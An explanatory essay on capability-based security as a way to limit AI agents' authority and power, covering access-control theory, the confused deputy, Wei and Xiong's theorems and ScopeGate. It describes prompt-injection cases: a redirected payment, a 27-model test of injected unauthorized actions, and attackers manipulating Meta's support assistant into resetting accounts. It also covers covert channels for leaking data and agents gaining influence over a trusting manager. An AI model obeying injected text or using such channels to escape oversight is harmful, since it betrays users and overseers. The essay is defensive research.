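# Can capability-based security limit the power an advanced AI accumulates?

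## Permissions, authority and power: the question and the terms

Capability-based security controls what computer programs can do. A program can act on a file, a server or a payment account only if someone has given it a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies the resource and permits its use. Operating system designers developed the idea in the 1960s, and security researchers now want to apply it to AI agents. Keeping an agent out of particular files is an old kind of problem, but it is harder to tell whether the same method limits how much power an agent can gain in pursuit of its goals, since people and companies gain power in many ways that don't involve computer permissions.

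An AI agent is, roughly, a language model in a loop. Given a goal, the model picks an action, reads the result and picks another until it judges the work finished. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to send an email or run a command, and ordinary software called a tool carries it out. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call such an agent "a subject that writes its own program". The user states the goal, and the agent chooses the tool calls, their order and any further agents it recruits. They argue that earlier access control rested on the assumption that trusted programmers had decided in advance which requests a program would make.

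Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server publishes a list of its tools with a description of each. The model reads the descriptions, and the software around it passes the model's requests to the server. According to Wei and Xiong, there were roughly 50 public servers at launch and more than 10,000 a year later. They also cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers, in which about 40% offered their tools without checking who was calling.

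Agents also read a lot of text their users did not write, such as web pages, emails and tool output. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in this material that the agent then follows as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to add text to something the agent will read. For example, an agent summarising a document may come across the line "also copy Bob" and send Bob the summary.

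### Two ways of granting access

Most computers control access by identity. Each resource has an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as a list of the principals with access to it. A principal is a person or program to which the system grants permissions and attributes actions. To open a file, a program only has to name it, and the system checks whether the principal the program runs as is on the file's list. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because the permission applies to everything the program does while it runs under that identity.

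Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), illustrate the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program must open the files itself, and since the user could have typed any names, it has to be able to read and write every file that the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) opens the two files first and passes `cat` a handle to each. `cat` needs only those two handles to do the job, although on an ordinary Unix machine it still runs with the user's full authority. According to Miller and Shapiro, a capability system differs from today's systems mainly by abolishing the first style.

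An agent that runs under a developer's account has all of the developer's permissions, just as `cp` has those of the user who runs it. If an injected instruction names another project the developer works on, the request succeeds because the developer is on that project's access list. Capability discipline means running a program so that it can act only through capabilities explicitly given to it, each as narrow as the task allows. Such an agent could still try to follow the injected instruction, but it would have no capability for the other project.

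*Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first designs, traces the term "capability" to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical operating system for running many users' programs at once. Each computation in their design had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it.

Least privilege is a separate idea, and its classic statement came nine years later in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. They wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Capabilities do not guarantee least privilege by themselves, since a single token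 for a company's entire cloud account is a valid capability but grossly violates the principle.

The phrase "necessary to complete the job" is ambiguous when applied to an agent. Wei and Xiong imagine an agent that has to draft a report from approved records. It could write the report locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions limited to what the second plan needs would technically satisfy the rule but still be excessive, because the first plan discloses nothing. So whoever grants the permissions has to judge the plan as well as the list of tools, usually before the agent has chosen a plan.

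### Permission, authority and power

A permission is an operation that a party may currently perform directly on a resource. Authority covers every effect the party can cause, either directly or through others that act on its requests.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority with an example. Alice has permission to read the password file on a Unix machine, and Bob does not. Alice can also send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it, although his permissions have not changed. That authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her behaviour. An administrator could therefore list every permission on the machine and still not know what Bob can find out. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both terms in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), with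 separate bounds for what a program has now and what it may eventually obtain.

The difference matters for least privilege, which could mean least permission or least authority. Miller and Shapiro think the original wording leaves unclear which is meant. An agent whose only permission is to send messages to one person has almost the least permission possible, but if that person does whatever the agent asks, the agent has as much authority as that person.

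What counts as a permission also depends on where one draws the line between the enforcing system and the programs that run on it. Suppose an agent may spend $200 a month. The operating system enforces only the agent's permission to call a payment program, and the payment program's code refuses to spend more than $200. At the operating system level, the spending limit is therefore part of another program's behavior. An accountant who treats the payment program as part of the system would call "spend $200" the permission. The agent can cause the same effects under either description, which is why Miller and Shapiro call permission relative and authority invariant.

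Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including by means that no permission system records, such as knowledge, money and influence. Information is the clearest case. If an agent has read a customer list and kept its contents, it still has that knowledge after a manager withdraws its permission to read the list. Wei and Xiong's model does not guarantee that delivered information can be taken back, because they consider this physically impossible. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that few systems kept any control over information after releasing it, and that those few kept only partial control.

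### The website agent

A small company uses an AI agent to maintain its website. The agent holds four capabilities. It can edit one code repository, deploy to one server, spend up to $200 a month on hosting and message one manager, who holds administrator rights over the company's systems. The manager has made each capability about as narrow as the work allows.

| Capability | Permission | Further authority | Power that no permission records |
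|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Read and change its files | Whatever colleagues' machines do when they run the changed code | Knowledge of how the company's software works |
| Server | Replace the running website | Whatever visitors' browsers do on loading the pages | Influence over what customers read and believe |
| Hosting budget | Buy up to $200 of hosting a month | Whatever programs on the rented machines do at its request | A record as a reliable paying customer |
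| Messages to the manager | Send text to one person | Whatever the manager does on request, with administrator rights | The manager's trust |

The permissions make a short list that anyone can check. The authority is harder to state, mostly because of the last row. With the same four capabilities, the agent's authority stays close to its permissions if the manager examines each request sceptically, but is something near an administrator's if the manager habitually approves whatever arrives.

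The last column also changes with time. After a year of good work, the agent may know the company's systems better than anyone on the staff, and the manager may have stopped reading its requests closely, even though its permissions are the same as at the start. This can happen without any scheming by the agent. However, the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, gives a reason to expect some agents to pursue such advantages deliberately.

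### A narrow claim and a wide one

People who recommend capability discipline for AI can be making either of two claims. The narrow claim is that the discipline limits what an agent can do through the systems that enforce it. The website agent cannot deploy to a second server, regardless of its intelligence or what it has read, because it holds no token for that server. The wide claim is that the discipline limits the agent's power over the world. Someone can accept the narrow claim and reject the wide one. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* contains an early warning against inferring the wide claim from the narrow one: concentrating on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", may produce false confidence in the system as a whole.

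Wei and Xiong state the narrow claim precisely. They describe a grant as a set of permitted effects, such as disclosing a certain summary to Alice or spending up to $50. Each tool call comes with a certified list of every effect it could have. If those lists are complete, and if every effect has to pass a checkpoint that blocks any call whose list goes beyond the grant, then every effect that occurs is within the grant. The proof takes two lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the two conditions. Wei and Xiong say that they specify such a system but have not measured one in operation.

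Their central thesis, which goes further than the theorem, is that authorization, and not model alignment, is the control plane for AI agents. Alignment means training a model to have the aims its makers intend, and a control plane is the layer of a system that decides what the rest of it may do. The thesis is persuasive as advice about where to put the checks, because a checkpoint that compares a request with a grant does not depend on the model's good judgement. It is weaker as a claim about power. A complete list of the effects of the website agent's messages to the manager would arguably have to include anything the manager might do after reading one. The manager has administrator rights and could do almost anything, so the checkpoint would have to refuse every message. If the list leaves out the manager's actions, the theorem holds only for effects that do not come about through the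 manager.

A more cautious endorsement comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, the first of which is least privilege, meaning that an agent should have only the access its current task needs and any increase should require explicit authorisation. The stated aim is only to limit the impact of a compromised or misbehaving agent. The other nine principles include human oversight and interruptibility, which suggests that the contributors did not expect least privilege to be enough on its own.

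Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Paradigm Regained*, comes closest to the wide claim in a book with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann. Their chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, opposes building one all-powerful system with the right values. They prefer many specialised systems that make requests of one another, each with limited means and held in check by the rest. Their model is the United States Constitution, which they read as giving each official the least power the job required and deliberately setting institutions against one another. *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of the book (Duettmann, 2024), treats computer security, from the hardware up to the user interface, as something any desirable future will rely on. But the chapter concedes that security alone misses some harmful actions, such as those from which the agent itself profits, and that designers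 must analyse incentives too. Their version of the wide claim is therefore about a whole society of limited agents, and capability discipline is one part of what keeps each agent limited.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that any such restriction would hold a superintelligence for long. His *Superintelligence* (2014) treats confinement as at best a temporary and auxiliary measure, useful during development. A confined system is of little use unless somebody reads its output, and it can mislead that person with its arguments. In his view, safety must ultimately come from the system's goals.

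Bostrom and Miller agree that a single dominant AI would be dangerous, but disagree about how likely one is. Miller and co-authors argue that an agent will uphold the shared rules if it is a small player among many, because it then gains more from the others' cooperation than from breaking the rules. Bostrom thinks it quite possible that one system would get so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Capability discipline does not by itself keep an agent small if the agent can still build up knowledge, money and influence.

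## How authority spreads in a capability system, and what can be proved about its limits

The website agent starts with four capabilities but may later hold more. Programs in a capability system can pass capabilities to one another, and could hardly cooperate otherwise. Anyone who wants to limit the agent's authority needs to know every way a new capability could reach it, and whether they can work out in advance where capabilities could end up.

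### How a program obtains a capability

Miller and Shapiro describe a system as a collection of objects, such as programs, files and devices. A capability is a reference from one object to another, and an object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. A program can get a reference in four ways. It may have had the reference when the system started (initial conditions). If it creates a new object, it receives the only reference to that object (parenthood). Its creator can give it some of the references the creator holds (endowment). A program that holds references to two other objects, Bob and Carol, can send Bob its reference to Carol in a message (introduction). The website agent received its four capabilities by endowment. If it starts a helper program, it can give the helper access to the repository, but not to a second server, because it holds no reference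 to one.

None of these steps can connect two groups of objects that have no references between them. A new object starts with references only to things its creator could already reach, so it belongs to its creator's group. An introduction needs a sender that holds references to both parties, so all three must already be in the same group. The two groups stay separate however many steps follow. Miller and Shapiro call this "only connectivity begets connectivity". An engineer can therefore trace references to find an upper limit on what a program could ever reach, without reading any program's code.

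A capability system can limit how authority spreads only if programs can't forge references or communicate without them. C++ fails this test because a program can forge a reference by turning an ordinary number into a pointer. Java and Smalltalk fail because their shared global variables let objects communicate without holding references to each other.

The rule also doesn't cover data. A program can have any number it can work out, whether that number is 3 or someone's private key. This is harmless as long as knowing a number gives no access to anything. But a capability is itself information, as Bishop (1988) points out in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*. Capability systems therefore normally keep the tokens where ordinary programs cannot read or copy them. Many web services instead issue access keys that are plain strings of text. An agent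 that finds such a key in a log file gains access without any introduction, so the argument about the two groups fails.

Another gap is that Miller and Shapiro model a screen or a network link as a device but do not explain how it connects to the outside world. When the website agent messages the manager, the message leaves the system through one device, and the effects of whatever the manager then does come back in through another.

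### Attenuation and revocation

Passing on a capability unchanged gives the recipient full and permanent use of it. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability and passing that on instead. A capability system needs no special feature for this, because a programmer can write a small object that controls access to the real one.

The standard example is the caretaker, which David Redell described in 1974. Suppose the manager wants the agent to be able to deploy to a second server until Friday. The manager creates two small objects that share a variable holding a reference to the server. One object, the forwarder, relays every message it receives to whatever the variable refers to. The other, the revoker, empties the variable. The manager gives the agent the forwarder and keeps the revoker. On Friday the manager uses the revoker, and the agent's messages no longer reach the server. A forwarder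 can also filter messages, for instance by relaying requests to deploy but not requests to delete. The server must never reply with a direct reference to itself, since the agent could then bypass the forwarder.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the claim, which some researchers argued for decades, that nobody can revoke a capability. The paper calls this the "Irrevocability Myth". Miller and Shapiro trace the mistake to an analysis that considers only permissions. The agent never had permission to use the second server. It had permission to use the forwarder, which it keeps after Friday, so an analyst who looks only at permissions sees nothing revoked, even though the agent has lost authority.

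The same confusion can mislead an auditor. Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer investigating a compromised object should get a list of everyone with permission to use it. The agent would not be on the second server's list, because it reached that server through the forwarder. A company that limits access by using forwarders will therefore learn less from its permission lists than one that grants access directly.

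Attenuation matters more for AI agents because they often delegate to other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the capability sets along the chain of delegation. If a planning agent may use the repository and the server, and its helper may use the repository and an email account, the helper may use only the repository when working for the planner. Tallam argues from the design's structure that this limit holds, but does not prove it formally. It held in every trial of a reference implementation.

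### The safety question

Attenuation controls a single handover. It is harder to tell whether a long series of allowed handovers could eventually give a particular party a particular right. Computer scientists call this the safety question, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman defined it precisely in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

"Protection in Operating Systems" represents a system's permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the matrix. Each command first checks that certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a short list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner enter "read" for that file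 in a friend's row. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that did not contain it.

Taken literally, this means almost every useful system counts as unsafe, because owners can share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise deleting the owner from the matrix before running the test, along with anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The test therefore depends on a judgement about how some parties will behave.

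They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. The proof uses Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any given Turing machine:

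- A subject represents each tape cell, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds to itself.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The machine's current state is a further right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that tests for these rights and rewrites them. If the machine runs past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject.

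The right that represents the final state then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered the safety question would therefore also determine whether the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

The question becomes decidable if commands cannot create new subjects or objects, but it is then as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so answering it probably takes exponential time. The question is also decidable if every command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues thought such systems too restricted to be realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard the one-operation case is.

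A 1976 theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every system, whether it is safe. Harrison and colleagues, who proved it, cautioned that it leaves open proofs about particular systems. Miller and Shapiro write that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which no general method can decide safety, but that at least three protection systems have rules for which one can. A designer can choose such rules from the start, but a company whose agent works across several vendors' permission systems hasn't done so and has no particular reason to think the combined rules are of this kind.

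### The take-grant model

According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented a system in 1976 for which an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the system's size. Their take-grant model represents permissions as a graph. An arrow labelled with rights runs from each holder to each thing it has those rights over. Subjects can act, and objects such as files are passive.

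The model has four rules, and only subjects can apply them. A subject with the *take* right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with the *grant* right over something can give it any right the subject holds. Any subject can *create* a new subject or object and hold any rights over it. Any subject can also *remove* its own rights.

Rights can also move against the direction of an arrow, so a channel that someone set up for delegating in one direction works in both. Suppose Alice can grant rights to Bob, but Bob has no rights over Alice. Bob can still send her a right if both cooperate. Alice creates a mailbox over which she has the take and grant rights, and she gives Bob the grant right over it. Bob puts the right he wants to send in the mailbox, and Alice takes it out.

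Bishop calls a maximal group of subjects joined by take or grant arrows an island. Any member of an island can obtain any right that another member holds. Rights can cross between islands through passive objects, but only if the arrows fit certain patterns, which Bishop calls bridges. For example, rights can cross if two subjects can each take from a chain of folders leading to the other. If both can only grant rights to a shared folder, no rights can cross, because neither subject can take any out.

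In general, a subject can obtain a right exactly when a subject or object already holds it and a series of islands and bridges connects the subject to that holder. If the holder is passive, the series must end at a subject that can take from it. These conditions depend only on the initial graph. Creating more subjects does not let anyone obtain a right that the conditions rule out, so checking them takes linear time even if the number of possible new subjects is unlimited. The result differs from that for the 1976 matrix because take-grant has four simple, fixed rules, whereas Harrison and colleagues allowed any set of commands, including sets complicated enough to carry out a computation.

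### The website agent's graph

The website agent's graph has two main subjects, the agent and the manager. Arrows run from the agent to the repository (read and write), to the first server (deploy), to a payment program (request payment) and to the manager (send messages). The manager has arrows to the same repository, server and payment program, and to a second server. It also has a grant arrow to the agent, since an administrator can issue the agent further capabilities.

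The agent can obtain the right to deploy to the second server after a single grant, because the grant arrow puts the agent and the manager on one island and the manager holds that right. The same is true of every other right the manager could pass on. Narrowing the agent's original four capabilities would not change this.

The "can share" test assumes that every subject cooperates fully. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) added a second test, "can steal". A party can steal a right if it lacks the right at the start and can obtain it without any original owner granting that right to anyone. Snyder proved that a subject can do this exactly when it can obtain the take right over something that holds the right it wants. Nobody in the website agent's graph has a take right over the manager or any other holder of the right to deploy. No rule can introduce such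 a take right over something that already exists, because take and grant only copy existing rights. So the agent cannot steal the right to deploy.

Small changes to the graph alter these answers. Suppose the company installs a backup program that can copy any of the manager's capabilities and pass capabilities to the agent. The program can take the deploy right from the manager and grant it to the agent while the manager does nothing. If the company instead gives the job of issuing capabilities to someone the agent cannot contact, and lets the agent send the manager only text, the manager cannot pass the agent any right.

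| Arrangement | Can the agent obtain the right if the manager cooperates? | Can it obtain the right if the manager never grants it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager can issue capabilities to the agent | Yes | No |
| Same, plus the backup program | Yes | Yes |
| Manager cannot issue capabilities, text messages only | No | No |

In the first arrangement, the two answers differ only because the tests make different assumptions about the manager. If the manager grants nothing, the agent keeps its four capabilities. If the manager grants whatever the agent asks for, the limit becomes everything the manager can grant. Real managers approve some requests and refuse others, and the graph does not show which.

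The assumption that the owner never grants the right is also weaker than it appears. Snyder's definition of theft allows the owner to help in other ways, and he notes that someone could dupe the owner into doing so. For example, the manager might refuse the agent the deploy right but give it access to a credentials folder that happens to contain the same right. Snyder considers a stricter definition, in which owners do nothing at all, equally reasonable. He also gives a method for finding the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move. In the deploy example, only one subject must act, either the manager for sharing or the backup program for theft.

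Even in the third arrangement, the agent has more influence than the answer "no" suggests. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. In a de jure transfer, a user gains the right to read something. In a de facto transfer, the user gets the information without the right, usually as a copy from someone else. The paper adds rules for de facto transfers. Under these rules, for example, if the manager can read the customer database and write to the agent, the agent counts as able to read the database.

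*Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1990) gives tests for this kind of transfer as well, both with and without the help of those who have direct access. It also shows that ruling out every transfer of rights or information requires having no path of the relevant kinds between any two subjects. The website agent cannot meet that standard, because its job includes writing to the manager.

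### Bounds that depend on behaviour

The information rules cover what the agent could learn, but not the manager deploying something to the second server because the agent asked. To include such effects, Miller and Shapiro distinguish two kinds of bound. An arrangement-only bound uses just the graph and assumes that every program might do anything the rules allow. A partly behavioural bound is tighter because it also uses knowledge of what some of the programs do. Drossopoulou and colleagues formally define a similar distinction between topological and behavioural bounds.

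The two bounds can differ greatly, as in the case of the payment program. On an arrangement-only analysis, the agent's authority might include the company's whole bank account, because the agent can send requests to a program with access to it. The $200 limit is in that program's code, so only a partly behavioural bound takes it into account.

Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that an ordinary capability system cannot let a program with "secret" clearance send messages to one with "top secret" clearance while blocking messages the other way. The lower program could send the higher one a capability, which the higher one could then use to send information back down. Miller and Shapiro answered with a few lines of code, in which one object lets the lower program write a number into a variable and a second lets the higher program read it. Both objects accept only whole numbers, so no capability can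 pass through. The arrangement of references doesn't show this restriction, so an analysis based only on that arrangement would still have to allow for Boebert's attack.

This method depends on code being short enough to understand. A programmer can be confident about how a caretaker or a one-way channel behaves after reading ten lines, but nobody can read a language model's weights or a manager's mind that way. It is probably sensible to rely on small, checked programs and assume the worst about everything else. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) does something similar for groups of AI agents by treating any communication path between two of them as possible influence in both directions. If the company assumes the worst about the manager, the upper bound on the website agent's authority is everything an administrator can do. The company can tighten that bound by relying on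 the manager's judgement or by giving the manager fewer rights, but not by narrowing the agent's own capabilities.

### Confinement and covert channels

Information can also escape by routes that no reference represents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure it would not leak the data to the program's owner.

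Miller and Shapiro solve part of this problem with references. In their example, Max sells Cassie the code for a calculator. Cassie starts the calculator herself and chooses its initial references, so it has no connection to Max unless she provides one. If Max instead offered the calculator as a service on his own website, Cassie could not tell what else it was connected to. Many companies use language models this way, through the developer's servers. They can control the tools the model calls, but the argument does not cover connections on the developer's side.

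The solution also covers only overt communication, meaning messages sent along references. Lampson listed six ways to leak data. Some use storage, such as a temporary file that the program's owner can look for. Others use what he called legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, whose amount can encode a message. The most troublesome are covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern as changes in speed. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect is enough to send a message reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

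Total isolation would stop these leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical. He proposed instead that the customer decide in advance everything that goes into such channels. For instance, the customer would fix the amount of the bill, and the operating system would hold the program to a set pattern of disk use. Where this takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

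The website agent's budget is a legitimate channel in this sense. If the agent can choose any monthly total from $0 to $200 in whole cents, it has 20,001 options, enough to convey about 14 bits a month to anyone who sees the bill. The company could close that channel by fixing the total. A web page can hold far more than 14 bits, and the company could not fix its content, because choosing that content is the agent's job. Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory from one use to the next, which would make an agent that maintains a website for a year much less useful.

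Covert channels mainly threaten secrecy and do not create new capabilities. But they can spread authority where access keys are plain text, since anyone who receives the text can use the key.

### Five theorems for AI agents

Wei and Xiong prove five results about access control for AI agents, each of which holds only under stated conditions. The third is the theorem described earlier about complete lists of effects.

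| Subject | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | No sub-agent gets more than the original grant allows | Every handover only narrows the grant, and checkpoints verify the signed credentials |
| Data | Nothing the agent reads can widen the grant | Grants and effect lists arrive signed, separately from ordinary text, and every call passes a checkpoint |
| Mediation | Every effect that occurs lies within the grant | Each tool's list of possible effects is complete, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
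| Budgets | Spending on a task never exceeds its budget | One ledger checks and reserves the money in a single step, and retries do not count twice |
| Composition | A request keeps all its restrictions as it crosses several systems | Each system passes on labels and restrictions with their meaning intact |

The conditions for the first two results are the easiest to meet when the agent is an AI, because a checkpoint can verify a signature without relying on the model's judgement. The checks also appear to be fast. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on one implementation, which was tested on 5,400 generated chains of delegation and took about 0.22 milliseconds to verify each step.

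But both results limit authority only relative to the grant. If a persuasive message leads the manager to sign a second, wider grant, both results still hold, because no sub-agent has exceeded its grant and no text has widened one. This is again the difference between "can share" and "can steal". The data theorem also allows text to influence which permitted effects occur, so it would still hold if a prompt injection made the website agent deploy a fraudulent page to the server it is allowed to use.

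The budget theorem covers one task at a time. If each task comes with a fresh $200, an agent that divides its work into five tasks can spend $1,000 without breaking any task's limit. Limiting an agent's total spending this way is hard because the agent usually decides how to divide up the work. Wei and Xiong propose a rolling budget for the principal on whose behalf the tasks run, but they list a ledger that works across organisations as an open problem.

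Current software does not meet the condition for composition. Neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol that agents use to contact one another, has built-in fields for the necessary labels. For example, one system may turn an instruction to send one summary to Alice into a credential that permits sending mail, and the next may check only that the credential is valid, so the restriction to Alice is lost even though both systems did a check.

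The mediation theorem has the most demanding condition. For tools run by other companies, engineers have to assemble the list of effects from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and an error in the list breaks the guarantee without warning. A single service without a checkpoint also breaks it. General-purpose tools make the condition harder to meet. The website agent can write code that does anything the machines running it can do, so its changes to the repository raise the same problem as its messages to the manager.

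Wei and Xiong's guarantees do not cover covert channels. They require fresh human approval for effects that nobody can undo, such as payments and disclosures. On the website agent's team, that approval would presumably come from the manager, whose behaviour none of the five theorems describes.

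## Confused deputies and AI agents run on capabilities

Limits on how capabilities spread determine which ones a program can acquire. But a program can still do harm with capabilities it legitimately holds if someone who lacks that authority can influence how it uses them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler accident that had convinced him capabilities were necessary.

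### Hardy's compiler

The accident happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

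The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned the name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty piece of code. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to write there. It could have refused to write to BILL, but then someone would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. Tymshare kept patching its rules for opening files, which contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

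He concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. Users lent it their own authority by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files.

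Capabilities remove the fault without any extra rule. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output passes in a capability for the output file, much as the shell passes open files to `cat`. The compiler uses the first capability to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging output. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for that file, so can't pass one in. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

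This solution relies on the compiler using the right capability for each job. That is much harder to arrange with a language model than it was with the compiler, where a programmer had written one line of code for the statistics and another for the debugging output, and each line could refer to its own token.

### Why AI agents bring the problem back

Suppose the website agent pays its hosting bill using the supplier's account number from an invoice on a web page. If an attacker replaces that number with their own, the agent pays the attacker. This happens even though the manager issued every capability the agent used and the agent has very few tools.

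As in Hardy's story, the attacker supplied a name and the agent acted on it with its own authority. But the web page can carry only text, not a capability, so the agent has to match the words it reads to a capability it already holds. Hardy's compiler could keep its two authorities apart in its code. A language model receives the manager's request, the web page and the descriptions of all its tools as one long stretch of text, and any part of that text can influence any call it makes. Giving the model only a few tools limits what its calls can do, but doesn't make it possible to tell whose purpose a particular call serves.

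Narrower capabilities help when the manager knows the recipient in advance. If the manager issues a capability to pay one named hosting company, which is Hardy's solution, the agent has no account number to get wrong. This doesn't work for an agent that has to pay whichever suppliers send invoices, because someone has to decide whether to pay the supplier named on each invoice, and companies buy such agents largely to avoid making that decision themselves.

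Common software for building agents does not, by default, check the values in a model's tool call against a policy before the tool runs. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this in an audit of the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex (another general framework for agents) and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools the agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", where "capability" means a tool on the agent's menu and not a token.

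LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by name, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it, so a correctly formatted account number passes even if it belongs to an attacker. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LlamaIndex handles calls in much the same way. Developers can add a step in which a person approves the call, but they have to build it themselves. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose the permitted actions and restrict the access key, and within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may add further checks, which the audit did not cover.

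These defaults matter only if models write such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which an injected instruction presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for fifteen flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted the action every time, to a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did. The rates count attempts in a sandbox, not successful breaches. They also come from one researcher's collection of single-turn attacks, so the gap between the two groups is better supported than either number.

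The wording of the injection strongly affected how often the models attempted the unauthorized action. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 0.283 with a crude injection to 1.000 with one that presented the action as necessary for the task, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from zero to 0.571. The more effective injection makes the attacker's purpose look like the user's, and a tool list does not protect against that.

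Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It blocks any call that uses a tool the company's policy doesn't list, gives a restricted argument a value that isn't on an approved list, or makes a payment above a ceiling. For actions that would do damage if repeated, it also requires a unique reference, so that a loop cannot send the same payment twice. If an error occurs, it blocks the call. ScopeGate blocked the payout change from the demonstration because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

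ScopeGate also blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it. One of those attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, where a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number" passed the ceiling check because that value is not greater than anything. In another test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all.

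ScopeGate's protection depends on keeping the model's output from influencing the policy, even indirectly. If the agent could add accounts to the approved list, an injection that corrupted the payment could also corrupt the list. The approved list therefore does the same job as a capability for each account. It is also limited in the same way, because someone other than the agent must know the right accounts beforehand.

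### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through requests to Meta's AI support assistant, whose job was to help people who were locked out. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video the attackers circulated. The attacker connected through a network address near the target's home town, started a password reset, and asked the assistant in a chat to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code was enough to reset the password.

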